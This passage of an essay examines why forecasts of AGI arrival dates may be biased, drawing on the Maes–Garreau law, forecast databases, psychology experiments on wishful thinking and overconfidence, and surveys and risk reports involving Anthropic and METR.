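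Nobody can check this result, because Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, revived the idea in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 essay on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it affected predictions about other technologies too. According to Kelly's Maes–Garreau law, favourable predictions about future technology are mostly for dates within the forecaster's own expected lifetime.

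Kelly's law is a much weaker claim than Maes's. She reported dates that bunched around a particular birthday, whereas his law covers any date before the forecaster's death. A thirty-year-old who predicts AGI in ten years satisfies it, and so does almost anyone else with a short timeline, whatever their reasons. Even so, Kelly's evidence for the law was poor. He and a researcher collected all the singularity predictions they could find, and only half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even assuming that everyone lives to 100. Kurzweil, for example, will turn 97 in 2045, so his singularity date passes Kelly's test by three years, but it would fail by seventeen if the assumed lifespan were 80.

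Kelly also suggested a cause other than wishful thinking. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they may place events within their lifetimes. He pointed out that other big changes, including China's economy overtaking America's and the world's population peaking, were also expected around 2040, by which time most baby boomers would be dead. But demographers project the population peak from birth and death rates, so its date is probably a coincidence.

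### Testing the law

Armstrong and Sotala tested the stronger version of the law, in which people place AGI close to their own deaths. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Only 95 of these included a timeline for human-level AI. Some of the others were arguments that computers could never think because they have no bodies.

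Few of the 95 named a single clear year, so Armstrong assigned one to each. He took the midpoint of a range and rounded down, so "2020 to 2045" would become 2032. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% probability, Armstrong used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median date. He didn't adjust dates for partial or superintelligent AI, because the database contained about equal numbers of each.

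Other statements needed more judgement. Vinge's 1993 prediction of "within thirty years" gives 2023 if it is read as a deadline, but 2008 if it is read as a range and the midpoint is used. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers to decide such cases, but another reader could have decided some differently.

For 55 predictions, the researchers could also estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of these predictions (22%) put the arrival of AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

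The 22% is only slightly higher than we would expect if forecasters ignored their own deaths and their predictions were spread evenly over Armstrong and Sotala's chart. The chart ran from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, a span of 61 years, so 11/61 of the predictions, or 18%, would fall within five years of the expected death. That is about ten predictions out of 55, and chance alone would produce twelve or more about 28% of the time. Real predictions aren't spread evenly, so this is only an illustration. But if forecasters commonly timed AGI to save themselves, the share should be far higher than a fifth. An earlier count, in Armstrong's blog post *AI timeline predictions*, was 6 out of 37, or 16%, and most of the dates were decades away from the forecaster's expected death.

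AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* tests the idea in another way, using a later version of the same data. If forecasters timed AGI by their own deaths, older ones would predict a shorter wait than younger ones because they have fewer years left. The correlation between age and predicted wait would then be strongly negative, and close to −1 if everyone timed it precisely. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in the predictions. AI Impacts concluded that the law has very little effect on predictions of human-level AI, unless something else is hiding the effect.

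Neither test shows that Maes was wrong about her colleagues. She looked at predictions of mind downloading, which would save a person's life directly, while human-level AI would not do so without further inventions. AI Impacts therefore thinks the law could still hold for downloading and the singularity. It also proposes testing for wishful thinking more broadly, by checking whether people who expect AGI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Psychologists have studied desirability bias more directly, in experiments that vary what people want to happen.

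### Always twenty years away

The other convenient choice is a date about twenty years ahead. Sceptics often joke that AGI has been twenty years away for decades. A date that keeps receding would suit researchers who want credit for working on something important without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers.

Armstrong and Sotala found some evidence that forecasters favor dates about two decades away. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The results for experts (21 of 62) and non-experts (13 of 33) were so similar that Armstrong and Sotala concluded expertise made no visible difference to AI timelines.

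That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, the public dataset never recorded whether each person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have misread a column that recorded how each person reached their prediction, where two of the possible entries were "expert authority" and "non-expert authority". They agree that this was an error. The combined figure of 36% doesn't depend on that column, but the split into 62 and 33 does, so it can't show whether experts predict differently from other people.

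Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and the waiting times they gave for AI were spread much like those in the rest. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong argued that well-informed, unbiased forecasters would be extraordinarily unlikely to give the same spread of waiting times as their mistaken predecessors. Fifteen is a small sample, though, and nobody in the database put AI more than fifty years ahead until the 1990s. Early sceptics tended to call AI impossible, so they gave no date to plot, while later ones said it might take a century or two.

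A forecaster who keeps putting AGI the same number of years away isn't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose AGI depends on one missing idea, and each year there is a 3.4% chance that somebody will find it, however long people have already been looking. The chance of waiting more than twenty years would then always be about 50%, so an honest forecaster could say "about twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010. But this forecaster couldn't cite recent progress as support for the date, because in this example progress doesn't bring the idea any closer.

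The database is also poorly suited to showing whether forecasters push their dates back as time passes, because that requires asking the same people again later. Musk has kept pushing back his date for AI that surpasses people. Surveys of AI researchers don't show this pattern, as their combined forecast for HLMI went from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

This evidence is limited. One person converted the predictions into dates, and only 55 of the predictions could be used to test the Maes–Garreau law. Wang and Potter collected published predictions, which may not represent what most researchers believed. The data end in 2012, before nearly all the progress that persuaded people to expect AGI soon.

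### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept nearly the same date for more than a quarter of a century. In a 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for the previous ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His more precise estimate had 2025 as the most likely year but a later average of 2028, because he allowed for the possibility that AGI would take much longer. He left the forecast unchanged at the end of 2011. TIME reports that in an interview that year he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028.

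The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports on a later interview, in which Legg again gave a 50% chance by 2028. That date was 17 years away in 2011 and is now about two years away. If he had always predicted 17 years ahead, his date would now be 2043.

Yet in a database that recorded only his 2011 forecast, Legg would have counted as evidence for the moving horizon, because 17 years falls inside the 16-to-25-year range. Anyone who picks a fixed date will be 16 to 25 years away from it at some point, so we can't use the 36% figure to distinguish people who keep moving their dates from people who don't.

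However, his two forecasts may be about different things. The recent one is for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which could also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. "Roughly human level" in 2009 sounds closer to minimal AGI, in which case his date has hardly changed. If he meant full AGI, it has slipped to between 2031 and 2034.

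Legg is only one example, and he stands out partly because his old date now looks plausible. People who also stuck to a date that has already passed, or that now seems absurd, get less attention. Still, a stake in DeepMind can't explain his choice of date, because he first gave it in 1999, about eleven years before he helped found the company. His forecast more likely influenced his career, since anyone who expects AGI within a few decades has a good reason to start a company to build it.

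### How honest forecasts can still be biased

Published dates could be too early on average even if every forecaster reports what they believe, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to enter the field, speak publicly and have their predictions recorded.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that AI researchers who think human-level machines are feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Someone's timeline depends partly on what they know about AI and partly on unrelated things, such as how optimistic they are in general. So even if AGI researchers learned nothing unusual on the job, they would expect AGI earlier than equally well-informed people chosen at random.

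Employers can strengthen this effect. Legg told TIME that he often brought up how soon AGI could arrive to see how applicants reacted, because he thought it important that they were comfortable thinking far beyond the state of the art. An employer who tests applicants this way will hire fewer sceptics.

People who expect impressive AI soon are more likely to say so, as Taylor noted in her yearly review. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that publishers probably prefer early predictions. It also suggests that people are more likely to state a view when they think others disagree with it, which could favour very late dates as well as very early ones.

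Finally, errors in recording predictions can leave out sceptics. Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database recorded a prediction for Kurzweil but none for Kapor. Wang and Potter's collection also contained several predictions of 70 years from people who had apparently been asked to choose between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Only people who chose the first option were included in the database. AI Impacts has since tried to remove such errors.

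A similar bias can arise even if nobody makes a recording error. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five may have no reason to. If each expects AI in the middle of their decade, the average date is 2050 among all ten people but 2025 among those who mention it in their books, even though every author is honest.

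The real effect of publication seems to be smaller. Surveys reduce it because respondents give a date whether or not they have something striking to announce. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements and very roughly estimated that the median date in public statements was less than ten years earlier than the median survey date.

Differences between groups of forecasters are larger. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorts the people in the database by occupation and gives the median date for predictions made since 2000.

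| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median date for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers were 18 years more optimistic than other AI researchers, who were 50 years more optimistic than outsiders. The second gap could easily be a fluke, because there were only six outsiders. AI Impacts also notes that computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar answers in a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

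AI Impacts treats the gaps as rough upper limits on the selection bias. The bias could therefore be as much as two decades for AGI researchers compared with their colleagues, and several more decades for AI researchers compared with outsiders. These are upper limits because expertise could explain some or all of the difference. People who work on AGI may expect it sooner because they know more about it.

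If AGI researchers predict early dates because optimists choose the field, listeners should adjust those dates later, but if the researchers do so because they understand the technology better, listeners should move their own dates towards the researchers'. To tell the two explanations apart, somebody would have to record people's timelines before they entered the field and then see how much the timelines changed as those people learned more.

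In late 2026, after unexpectedly fast progress, the AGI researchers' median of 2033 looks far more plausible than the outsiders' 2101. This is weak evidence that the researchers knew more, because uninformed optimists would also look good after such progress.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares how Anthropic's staff and American adults answered mostly the same questions. The staff have an unusually close view of AI and an obvious interest in its success. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

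According to a Korean-language summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August and weighted the answers to match the population. Anthropic polled its own employees and received 1,334 responses, which it didn't weight. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers excluded those answers when they calculated that 39% of the public expected a Nobel-level discovery, so the share of all adults was probably closer to a third. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% rose to 44%, still far below the figure for Anthropic's staff.

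Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. The staff may have good reason to expect faster progress, since they use AI more intensively and see new models first. 26% of Americans who use AI at work said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

The researchers favour an explanation of this kind. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to share a view of how automation affects jobs but to differ in their experience of what AI can do. The result doesn't rule out selection or self-interest, though. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and employees who own shares stand to gain if AI succeeds.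 A single survey of people who already work there can't separate these explanations. It would help to survey new employees on their first day and again two years later, and to ask unsuccessful applicants the same questions.

Whatever explains the staff's optimism, it looks better founded now than it did in August. Three months after the poll, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A strict judge could refuse to count this, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and Alpöge guided much of the work. But AI has already come so close to what the 91% predicted, with more than three years left, that it would be strange to dismiss their forecast as wishful thinking.

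### Dates and money

None of the datasets discussed here links AGI dates to funding rounds or share sales, so they can't show whether executives announce early dates to attract investors, as many people suspect. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that hype makes investors fear that an opportunity is about to disappear, which would give a company a reason to name an early date when it needs money. But he doesn't compare the timing of AI leaders' claims with the timing of their fundraising. OpenAI's 2025 forecast of AI discoveries was overcautious, which is slight evidence against the suspicion.

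Almost any date suits somebody, so readers can also easily find a motive for a date after hearing it. An early date can create urgency among investors, and a vague, distant one can hold their interest. A date twenty years away protects a researcher's reputation, and one forty years away may still offer a young forecaster hope of avoiding death. To test fairly for a particular motive, a researcher would have to specify in advance which dates it should produce.

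To test whether fundraising influences executives' forecasts, a study would need to collect the same executives' forecasts over several years and check whether their dates get earlier in the months before they seek money. It would also need forecasts from researchers who weren't raising money at the time, because a new model could lead everyone to predict earlier dates. Companies often raise money just after showing good results, so without that comparison an honest response to progress could look like a sales pitch.

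## How do wishes and rewards bend a forecast?

Even if researchers found that executives name earlier dates when they need money, they wouldn't know whether the executives were lying. One executive may be sincerely biased, wanting AGI so badly that he comes to believe it is near. Another may be exaggerating strategically, telling investors 2030 while privately expecting 2040.

To tell strategic exaggeration from sincere bias, someone has to compare a person's public forecasts with those they make in private when rewarded for accuracy. Exaggeration should shrink in the private forecasts, while bias should mostly remain. Outsiders can rarely test AI leaders this way, but psychologists have run such experiments with football fans and people predicting share prices.

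### Motivated reasoning

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the best-known account of sincere bias, distinguishes the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. People with the second goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias enters as they gather evidence for the case. Students who want to believe they will do well may remember more of their successes than their failures, and may work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to remember different things.

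Hopes can easily influence an AGI timeline. For example, using METR's latest doubling time instead of the average for its whole series moves the forecast date for working-year tasks from spring 2030 to autumn 2028. Someone hoping for the earlier date can argue that recent data reflect current methods, while someone hoping for the later one can argue that a long series is more reliable. Both arguments are reasonable, so either person could be biased without noticing.

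Kunda thought that people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, and that they often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong. If she is right, wishes can more easily shift a forecast by two years within a plausible range than produce a date the forecaster can't justify. Wishes should also have influenced AGI forecasts more in 1995 than they do now, because there was little evidence then to constrain them.

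She also reviewed experiments on making people more careful. Participants who expected to justify their judgements to others were less prone to several common errors, but in Philip Tetlock's studies this worked only if they knew about the requirement before they saw the evidence. Rewards for accuracy did not help when people had no better method to use, which is a problem for AGI forecasters, who have no agreed method.

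It is hard to show that a wish caused a particular judgement. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out that people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. Suppose an engineer joined an AI company because she expected AGI by 2030. If she readily accepts a study that supports short timelines, she may be doing so because she wants it to be right, or she may sensibly find it more credible because it fits what she already knew.

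Hutmacher and colleagues describe an experiment by Celniker and Ditto that tried to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes. Participants reported what they believed about a policy and what they wanted, then rated the methods of a fictitious study. Only some knew the study's results. Beliefs and wishes both affected the ratings. Researchers could run a similar test on AI forecasters by asking them how informative a benchmark is before and after they learn how the models scored. A forecaster who called Epoch AI's test of invention decisive before seeing the scores and worthless afterwards would need to explain the change.

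### How strong is wishful thinking?

Desirability bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) found the evidence for it "surprisingly thin". Many studies showed only that hopes and expectations are correlated. Before the 1932 American election, for instance, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But voters may have preferred a candidate because they expected him to win, or the same information may have shaped both their preference and forecast.

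Krizan and Windschitl found seventeen reports of studies in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants couldn't influence the outcome. In the earliest, from 1951, children said whether they expected to draw a picture card from a pack. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them a point. The difference was much smaller in a later version with undergraduates, who predicted a picture 61% of the time when it was desirable and 48% of the time when it was undesirable, across all the packs.

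In a review that combined twelve samples of adults, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. When researchers asked how likely the outcome was, instead of whether it would happen, the effect disappeared, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across nine samples. In five samples from more natural settings, the difference was 0.20, which psychologists usually call small.

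*The Desirability Bias In Predictions* (Windschitl, Smith and colleagues, 2010) proposes that people often judge the chances realistically, but guess in the direction they want when they have to make what feels like an arbitrary guess. If this also holds for AGI, wishes should especially affect forecasts that give a single date. Someone who thinks every year from 2028 to 2045 is about equally likely still has to pick one when a journalist asks for a date, and may pick the one they hope for. Asking for the probability of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2045 instead requires less guessing.

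Card games may not create strong wishes, though. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, thought a $5 prize was a poor substitute for the things people care about, so they studied fans of American professional football. During the 2008 season, 386 fans completed at least 14 of 17 weekly surveys in which they predicted the winner and margin of each game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. The best forecaster each week won a $50 gift card.

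Fans picked their own team to win 69% of the time, but those teams won exactly half their games. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite, or 16 points after the researchers adjusted for the bookmakers' odds, the team's quality and how well the fans knew it. The bias was largest in close games, and fans picked their team about 70% of the time when it had a 50% chance of winning. The bias also rose in weeks when fans said they wanted a win more, which is hard to explain by a fixed habit of loyalty.

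Over four months of results, football fans got better at telling which games their team would win, but they remained too optimistic overall. AGI forecasters get far less feedback than these fans did, so they have less chance to correct any similar bias.

Most of the fans' optimism seems to have been sincere, although a few people probably picked their own team out of loyalty without believing it would win. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 people to predict one game each and promised either $5 or $50 for a correct answer. Among fans predicting their own team's game, 81% picked their team for $5 and 76% for $50, a difference small enough to be chance. Simmons and Massey also singled out 313 "true believers", who said they were extremely motivated to be accurate, gave their chosen team more than a 50% chance, would be surprised if it lost, and said they truly believed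 their prediction. The fans among them were still biased toward their own team.

### Forecasting one's own project

People also tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, even when similar projects have run late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Massey and colleagues connect such errors to Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's distinction between the inside view, in which people work through the steps of their plan, and the outside view, in which they ask how long comparable projects took.

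Suppose a team plans six independent steps, each with an 85% chance of finishing on time. The chance that all six finish on time is only 38%. Someone who imagines each step going to plan will therefore be too optimistic, even if they don't wish for an early finish. The record of past projects already includes the illnesses, broken equipment and changes of mind that plans leave out.

Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months looks like an error of this kind if he meant Anthropic's own code. He correctly predicted where the company was heading but expected it to get there too soon. This is only one case, and OpenAI's forecast of AI discoveries was wrong in the other direction. An outside view could correct forecasts of a company's next product by using its past launches, but there are no finished AGI projects to compare with.

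Unlike football fans, company leaders also have some control over the outcome. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases from their review because wanting something can make it more likely. For example, an executive who wants AGI by 2028 can buy more computers. Simmons and Massey add that people may announce an optimistic date to motivate themselves. An executive who tells staff to expect AGI by 2028 may be setting a target that other people later repeat as a forecast.

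### When only the best forecaster wins

Forecasters can have good reason to name a date they don't think likely. Suppose ten of them compete for $1,000, which goes to whoever names the year closest to AGI's arrival and is split if there's a tie. All ten have the same evidence and see a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 2028, a 60% chance of 2035 and a 20% chance of 2045.

If everyone says 2035, they split the prize whatever happens and get $100 each. But if one forecaster switches to 2028, she has a 20% chance of winning the whole $1,000, which doubles her expected prize to $200 even though she thinks 2028 is 80% likely to be wrong. She could do equally well by saying 2045, so the contest rewards very late dates as much as very early ones.

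Other forecasters now have a reason to switch too. They stop gaining from a switch once two forecast 2028, six forecast 2035 and two forecast 2045, because each then expects $100 again. A reader of the ten forecasts would conclude that the field was divided, although all ten forecasters believe the same thing. The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen analysed contests like this one and also found that forecasters spread their forecasts too far apart.

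Competition can also lead forecasters to report probabilities they don't believe. Suppose two forecasters both see a 60% chance of AGI by 2035, and a prize goes to the one with the lower Brier score, which for a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if AGI arrives by then, 0 if it doesn't). If both say 60%, they tie and split the prize. If one says 100% instead, she has a 60% chance of winning the whole prize, even though her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. Saying 61% would give her the same chance against a rival who says 60%, but the rival could then say 62%, and each has a reason to keep going higher until both say 100%.

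Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler worked out a general version in 2007. LeCompte's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarises their finding that forecasters who want to beat others rationally state extreme probabilities, and exaggerate more the more competitive they are. Lichtendahl and Winkler suggest that listeners correct for this by moving the stated probabilities towards 50%. That makes sense for a claim of 95%, but 50% is not a neutral estimate for AGI by next March. Listeners would do better to adjust towards the estimates of forecasters who aren't competing.

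Audiences may reward AI leaders much as a $1,000 prize for the closest date would, if they remember one spectacular success and forget many misses, as LeCompte thinks investors do. Forecasters don't have to seek this reward deliberately. If broadcasters prefer guests with striking dates, people who sincerely hold extreme views will become more prominent than people with unremarkable forecasts.

### Advisers with an audience

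*Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* (Van Zant, 2021) measured how much confidence people add when they have an audience. Van Zant asked 216 online workers to predict whether each of ten shares would be above or below a given price, and to say how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%. Half worked in private. The rest acted as advisers who told a client how confident they were and earned a raffle ticket each time the client hired them.

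The client was really a program that imitated the choices of earlier participants. After the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the adviser's odds of getting the next job by 5%. Advisers saw who got hired and how accurate they had been, yet they remained more overconfident than people working in private. People working in private became less overconfident after a wrong answer, while advisers didn't, but this difference could be due to chance.

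In a second experiment, 362 people predicted the prices of five shares as advisers and then judged the same shares in private. This time Van Zant rewarded them for honest confidence, using a modified Brier score. Some people gave the chance that "I can accurately tell you" where the share price would be, and they claimed more confidence as advisers than in private. Others gave the chance that the price would be above or below the mark, and their public and private answers didn't reliably differ. People seem to have inflated their confidence mainly when it reflected on their own competence. If they had fooled themselves into believing their advice, the extra confidence should have carried over into their private answers.

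Strategy explains only part of this overconfidence, however. In the first experiment, average confidence was 81% but accuracy was 53%, and the advisers were only about three points more confident than the people working in private. In the second, participants were still overconfident in private, where honesty was rewarded. So most of the overconfidence was there without an audience. A company leader who seems too sure of a date may be just as sure in private.

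Van Zant's participants exaggerated how certain they were, not how soon something would happen, so the same motive could affect a professor who is sure that AGI is fifty years away. Interviewers might get more honest answers from both sides by asking how likely AGI is by a given year instead of how sure the speaker is.

### Who gains from which date?

Company leaders have the clearest interest in short timelines, which help them attract investors and ambitious staff. *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers regarded the companies' claims as marketing. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said that businesses had "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He thought their warnings served the same purpose, by suggesting that the technology was too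 dangerous to trust to anyone else.

Barfield also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were judging methods, not dates, and they answered before most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. The survey also doesn't show that company leaders were insincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, suggested a more innocent explanation to Barfield, that optimists are more likely to join the companies in the first place.

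Barfield quotes forecasts by Sam Altman and Amodei but no reply from them to the charge that such forecasts are marketing. Amodei had offered a defence of sorts two weeks earlier, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that predictions which once sounded crazy had come true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September he went on to argue that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that he called on the industry to slow down. Those would be odd things to say in a sales pitch. Kersting could reply that this is another warning that doubles as an advertisement, but that reply would make the charge of marketing as hard to disprove as Belsunces Gonçalves's account of deep hype.

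People who campaign for AI safety gain from short timelines too, because a danger three years away gets more attention than one thirty years away. But someone who fears that AGI will kill everyone presumably hopes it comes late, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation when that person predicts 2028. They may still be exaggerating for effect, or they may be sincerely alarmed. For most company leaders, hopes and rewards both favour an early date, which makes their motives harder to tell apart.

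Sceptics can earn a reputation for being level-headed by saying that AGI is decades away. Some also hope, for instance, that their skills will stay valuable or that a rival method will win. Neither these motives nor an executive's share options make a forecast wrong.

### Anthropic's August risk report

Companies may not always exaggerate progress when it suits them. Anthropic had a good opportunity to do so in August 2026, three months before it sold shares to the public. In its risk report that month, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors.

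The factor of two is part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

METR read a private version of the report along with other confidential data. According to Brinsa, the private version was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less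 than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had crossed it by November. Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, a claim it based on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed.

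Like Van Zant's comparison, this real-world case sets a public statement beside a more private one, and here the public one was more modest. Anthropic may have had a reason to be modest, because admitting to a dramatic acceleration invites calls for restrictions. It may also just have been cautious about a number that nobody can measure well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's own range for the later speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3. Given that uncertainty, "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible, even if it left readers thinking progress was slower than it was.

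The case refutes the rule that listeners should always tone down a company's claims, because anyone who did so in August would have ended up further from METR's estimate. But one example can't show that companies usually understate progress, and this one concerns how fast research was going, not when AGI will arrive.

### What a motive should change

A speaker's motive can make a statement less informative without making it less likely to be true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is three years away, and then hears an executive say that it is. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when it was true and only 20% of the time when it wasn't, the listener should raise the estimate to 53%. If the executive needs investors and would say it 80% of the time even when it wasn't true, the estimate should rise only to 22%.

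So a listener who discovers the motive should go back from 53% to 22%, and has no reason to go below the original 20%. Critics go too low when they treat a conflict of interest as evidence that AGI is far away, because the conflict shows only that the executive's statement is weak evidence.

Listeners should give more weight to an unexpected statement from the same executive. If he declines to predict AGI within three years, the listener's estimate should fall from 20% to 11%, because he would have made that prediction on even weak grounds. For the same reason, a committed sceptic who shortens their timeline tells listeners more than one who repeats their usual estimate.

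Motives also matter less when listeners can check the argument. An executive's financial interest doesn't alter the time horizons that METR publishes, and anyone can recalculate the trend. That interest matters a great deal when he says that unreleased models have convinced him, because listeners then depend on his honesty and judgement. The usual remedy is an outside evaluator with different incentives. Evaluators have interests too, however, since an organisation that assesses AI risk becomes more important as the risk grows. In the Anthropic case, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and say where they depended on evidence the company had redacted, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust.

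## Why do audiences believe a confident forecaster?

Listeners who can't check a forecaster's honesty or reasoning still have to decide how much to believe, and one cue is how sure the forecaster sounds. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or accuracy. They have studied it mostly by giving participants advisers who differ in confidence and recording whose advice the participants follow.

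Trusting a confident forecaster is often sensible, because people who know a lot about a subject tend to be surer of what they say about it, although the link can be weak. Confidence misleads listeners when it comes from something else, such as temperament or the wish to make a sale.

### The overconfident stock adviser

In three experiments, Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who gave the chance that each of several shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave probabilities that were too extreme. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* reports that the advisers judged 24 shares and were right about the same number of them. Two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident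 adviser.

People who chose the more confident adviser were choosing the worse one. Suppose both advisers predict 70% of the shares correctly. An adviser who always states 95% confidence has a Brier score of 0.27, compared with 0.21 for one who always states 70%, and a higher score means larger errors. A client who relied on the 95% forecasts would find them wrong 30% of the time, instead of the 5% he had been led to expect.

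The students thought the extreme adviser knew more. In the third experiment, his confidence also made them think he had been right more often, although he hadn't. Track records may therefore fail to correct the confidence heuristic, because confidence can affect how people perceive the record.

### When feedback is free, missing or costly

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when people can find out whether an adviser was right. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They could then revise their guesses after receiving advice from someone said to have seen a full-body picture. More accurate guesses earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

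The advisers were fictional. The confident ones were on average 95% sure that the weight fell within a particular ten-pound range, and the unsure ones were 30% sure. Half of each group gave the right range for five photographs in a row. The other half were wrong all five times, by 20 to 40 pounds.

In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each photograph, and confidence made advisers who were wrong less credible. On a five-point credibility scale, participants gave the confident, inaccurate adviser 2.23 and the unsure, inaccurate one 2.84. Among accurate advisers, the confident one scored slightly higher, at 4.00 against 3.67.

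In the second study, which had 377 participants, some learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, some learned nothing, and some could give up one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. The table shows how far participants moved from their first guess towards the advice, where 100% means they adopted it completely.

| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
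|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| None | 93% | 60% |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 77% | 54% |

The nine-point difference in the first row could easily be chance. When feedback was free, people followed accurate advisers much more than inaccurate ones, and confidence made no reliable difference. Without feedback, they followed confident advisers far more than unconfident ones, whether or not the advice was accurate.

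People's ratings of an adviser could differ from how much they followed his advice. Those who got no feedback on the confident, accurate adviser rated his credibility at 3.54, while those who could see that he was accurate rated it at 4.41. Yet both groups moved about equally far towards his advice. So a listener may sincerely claim to be sceptical of an executive's AGI date and still plan a career around it.

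When checking cost a ticket, 44% of participants paid at least once (53% with an unsure adviser and 35% with a confident one). Not paying was often reasonable, since the price was steep and even a perfect guess earned only two tickets. But people checked confident advisers less even though they relied on them more, and so had more to lose if those advisers were wrong. Those who never paid moved 83% of the way towards a confident adviser and 42% of the way towards an unsure one. Among those who paid, the adviser's confidence made no difference, but people who chose to pay may have been more careful to begin with.

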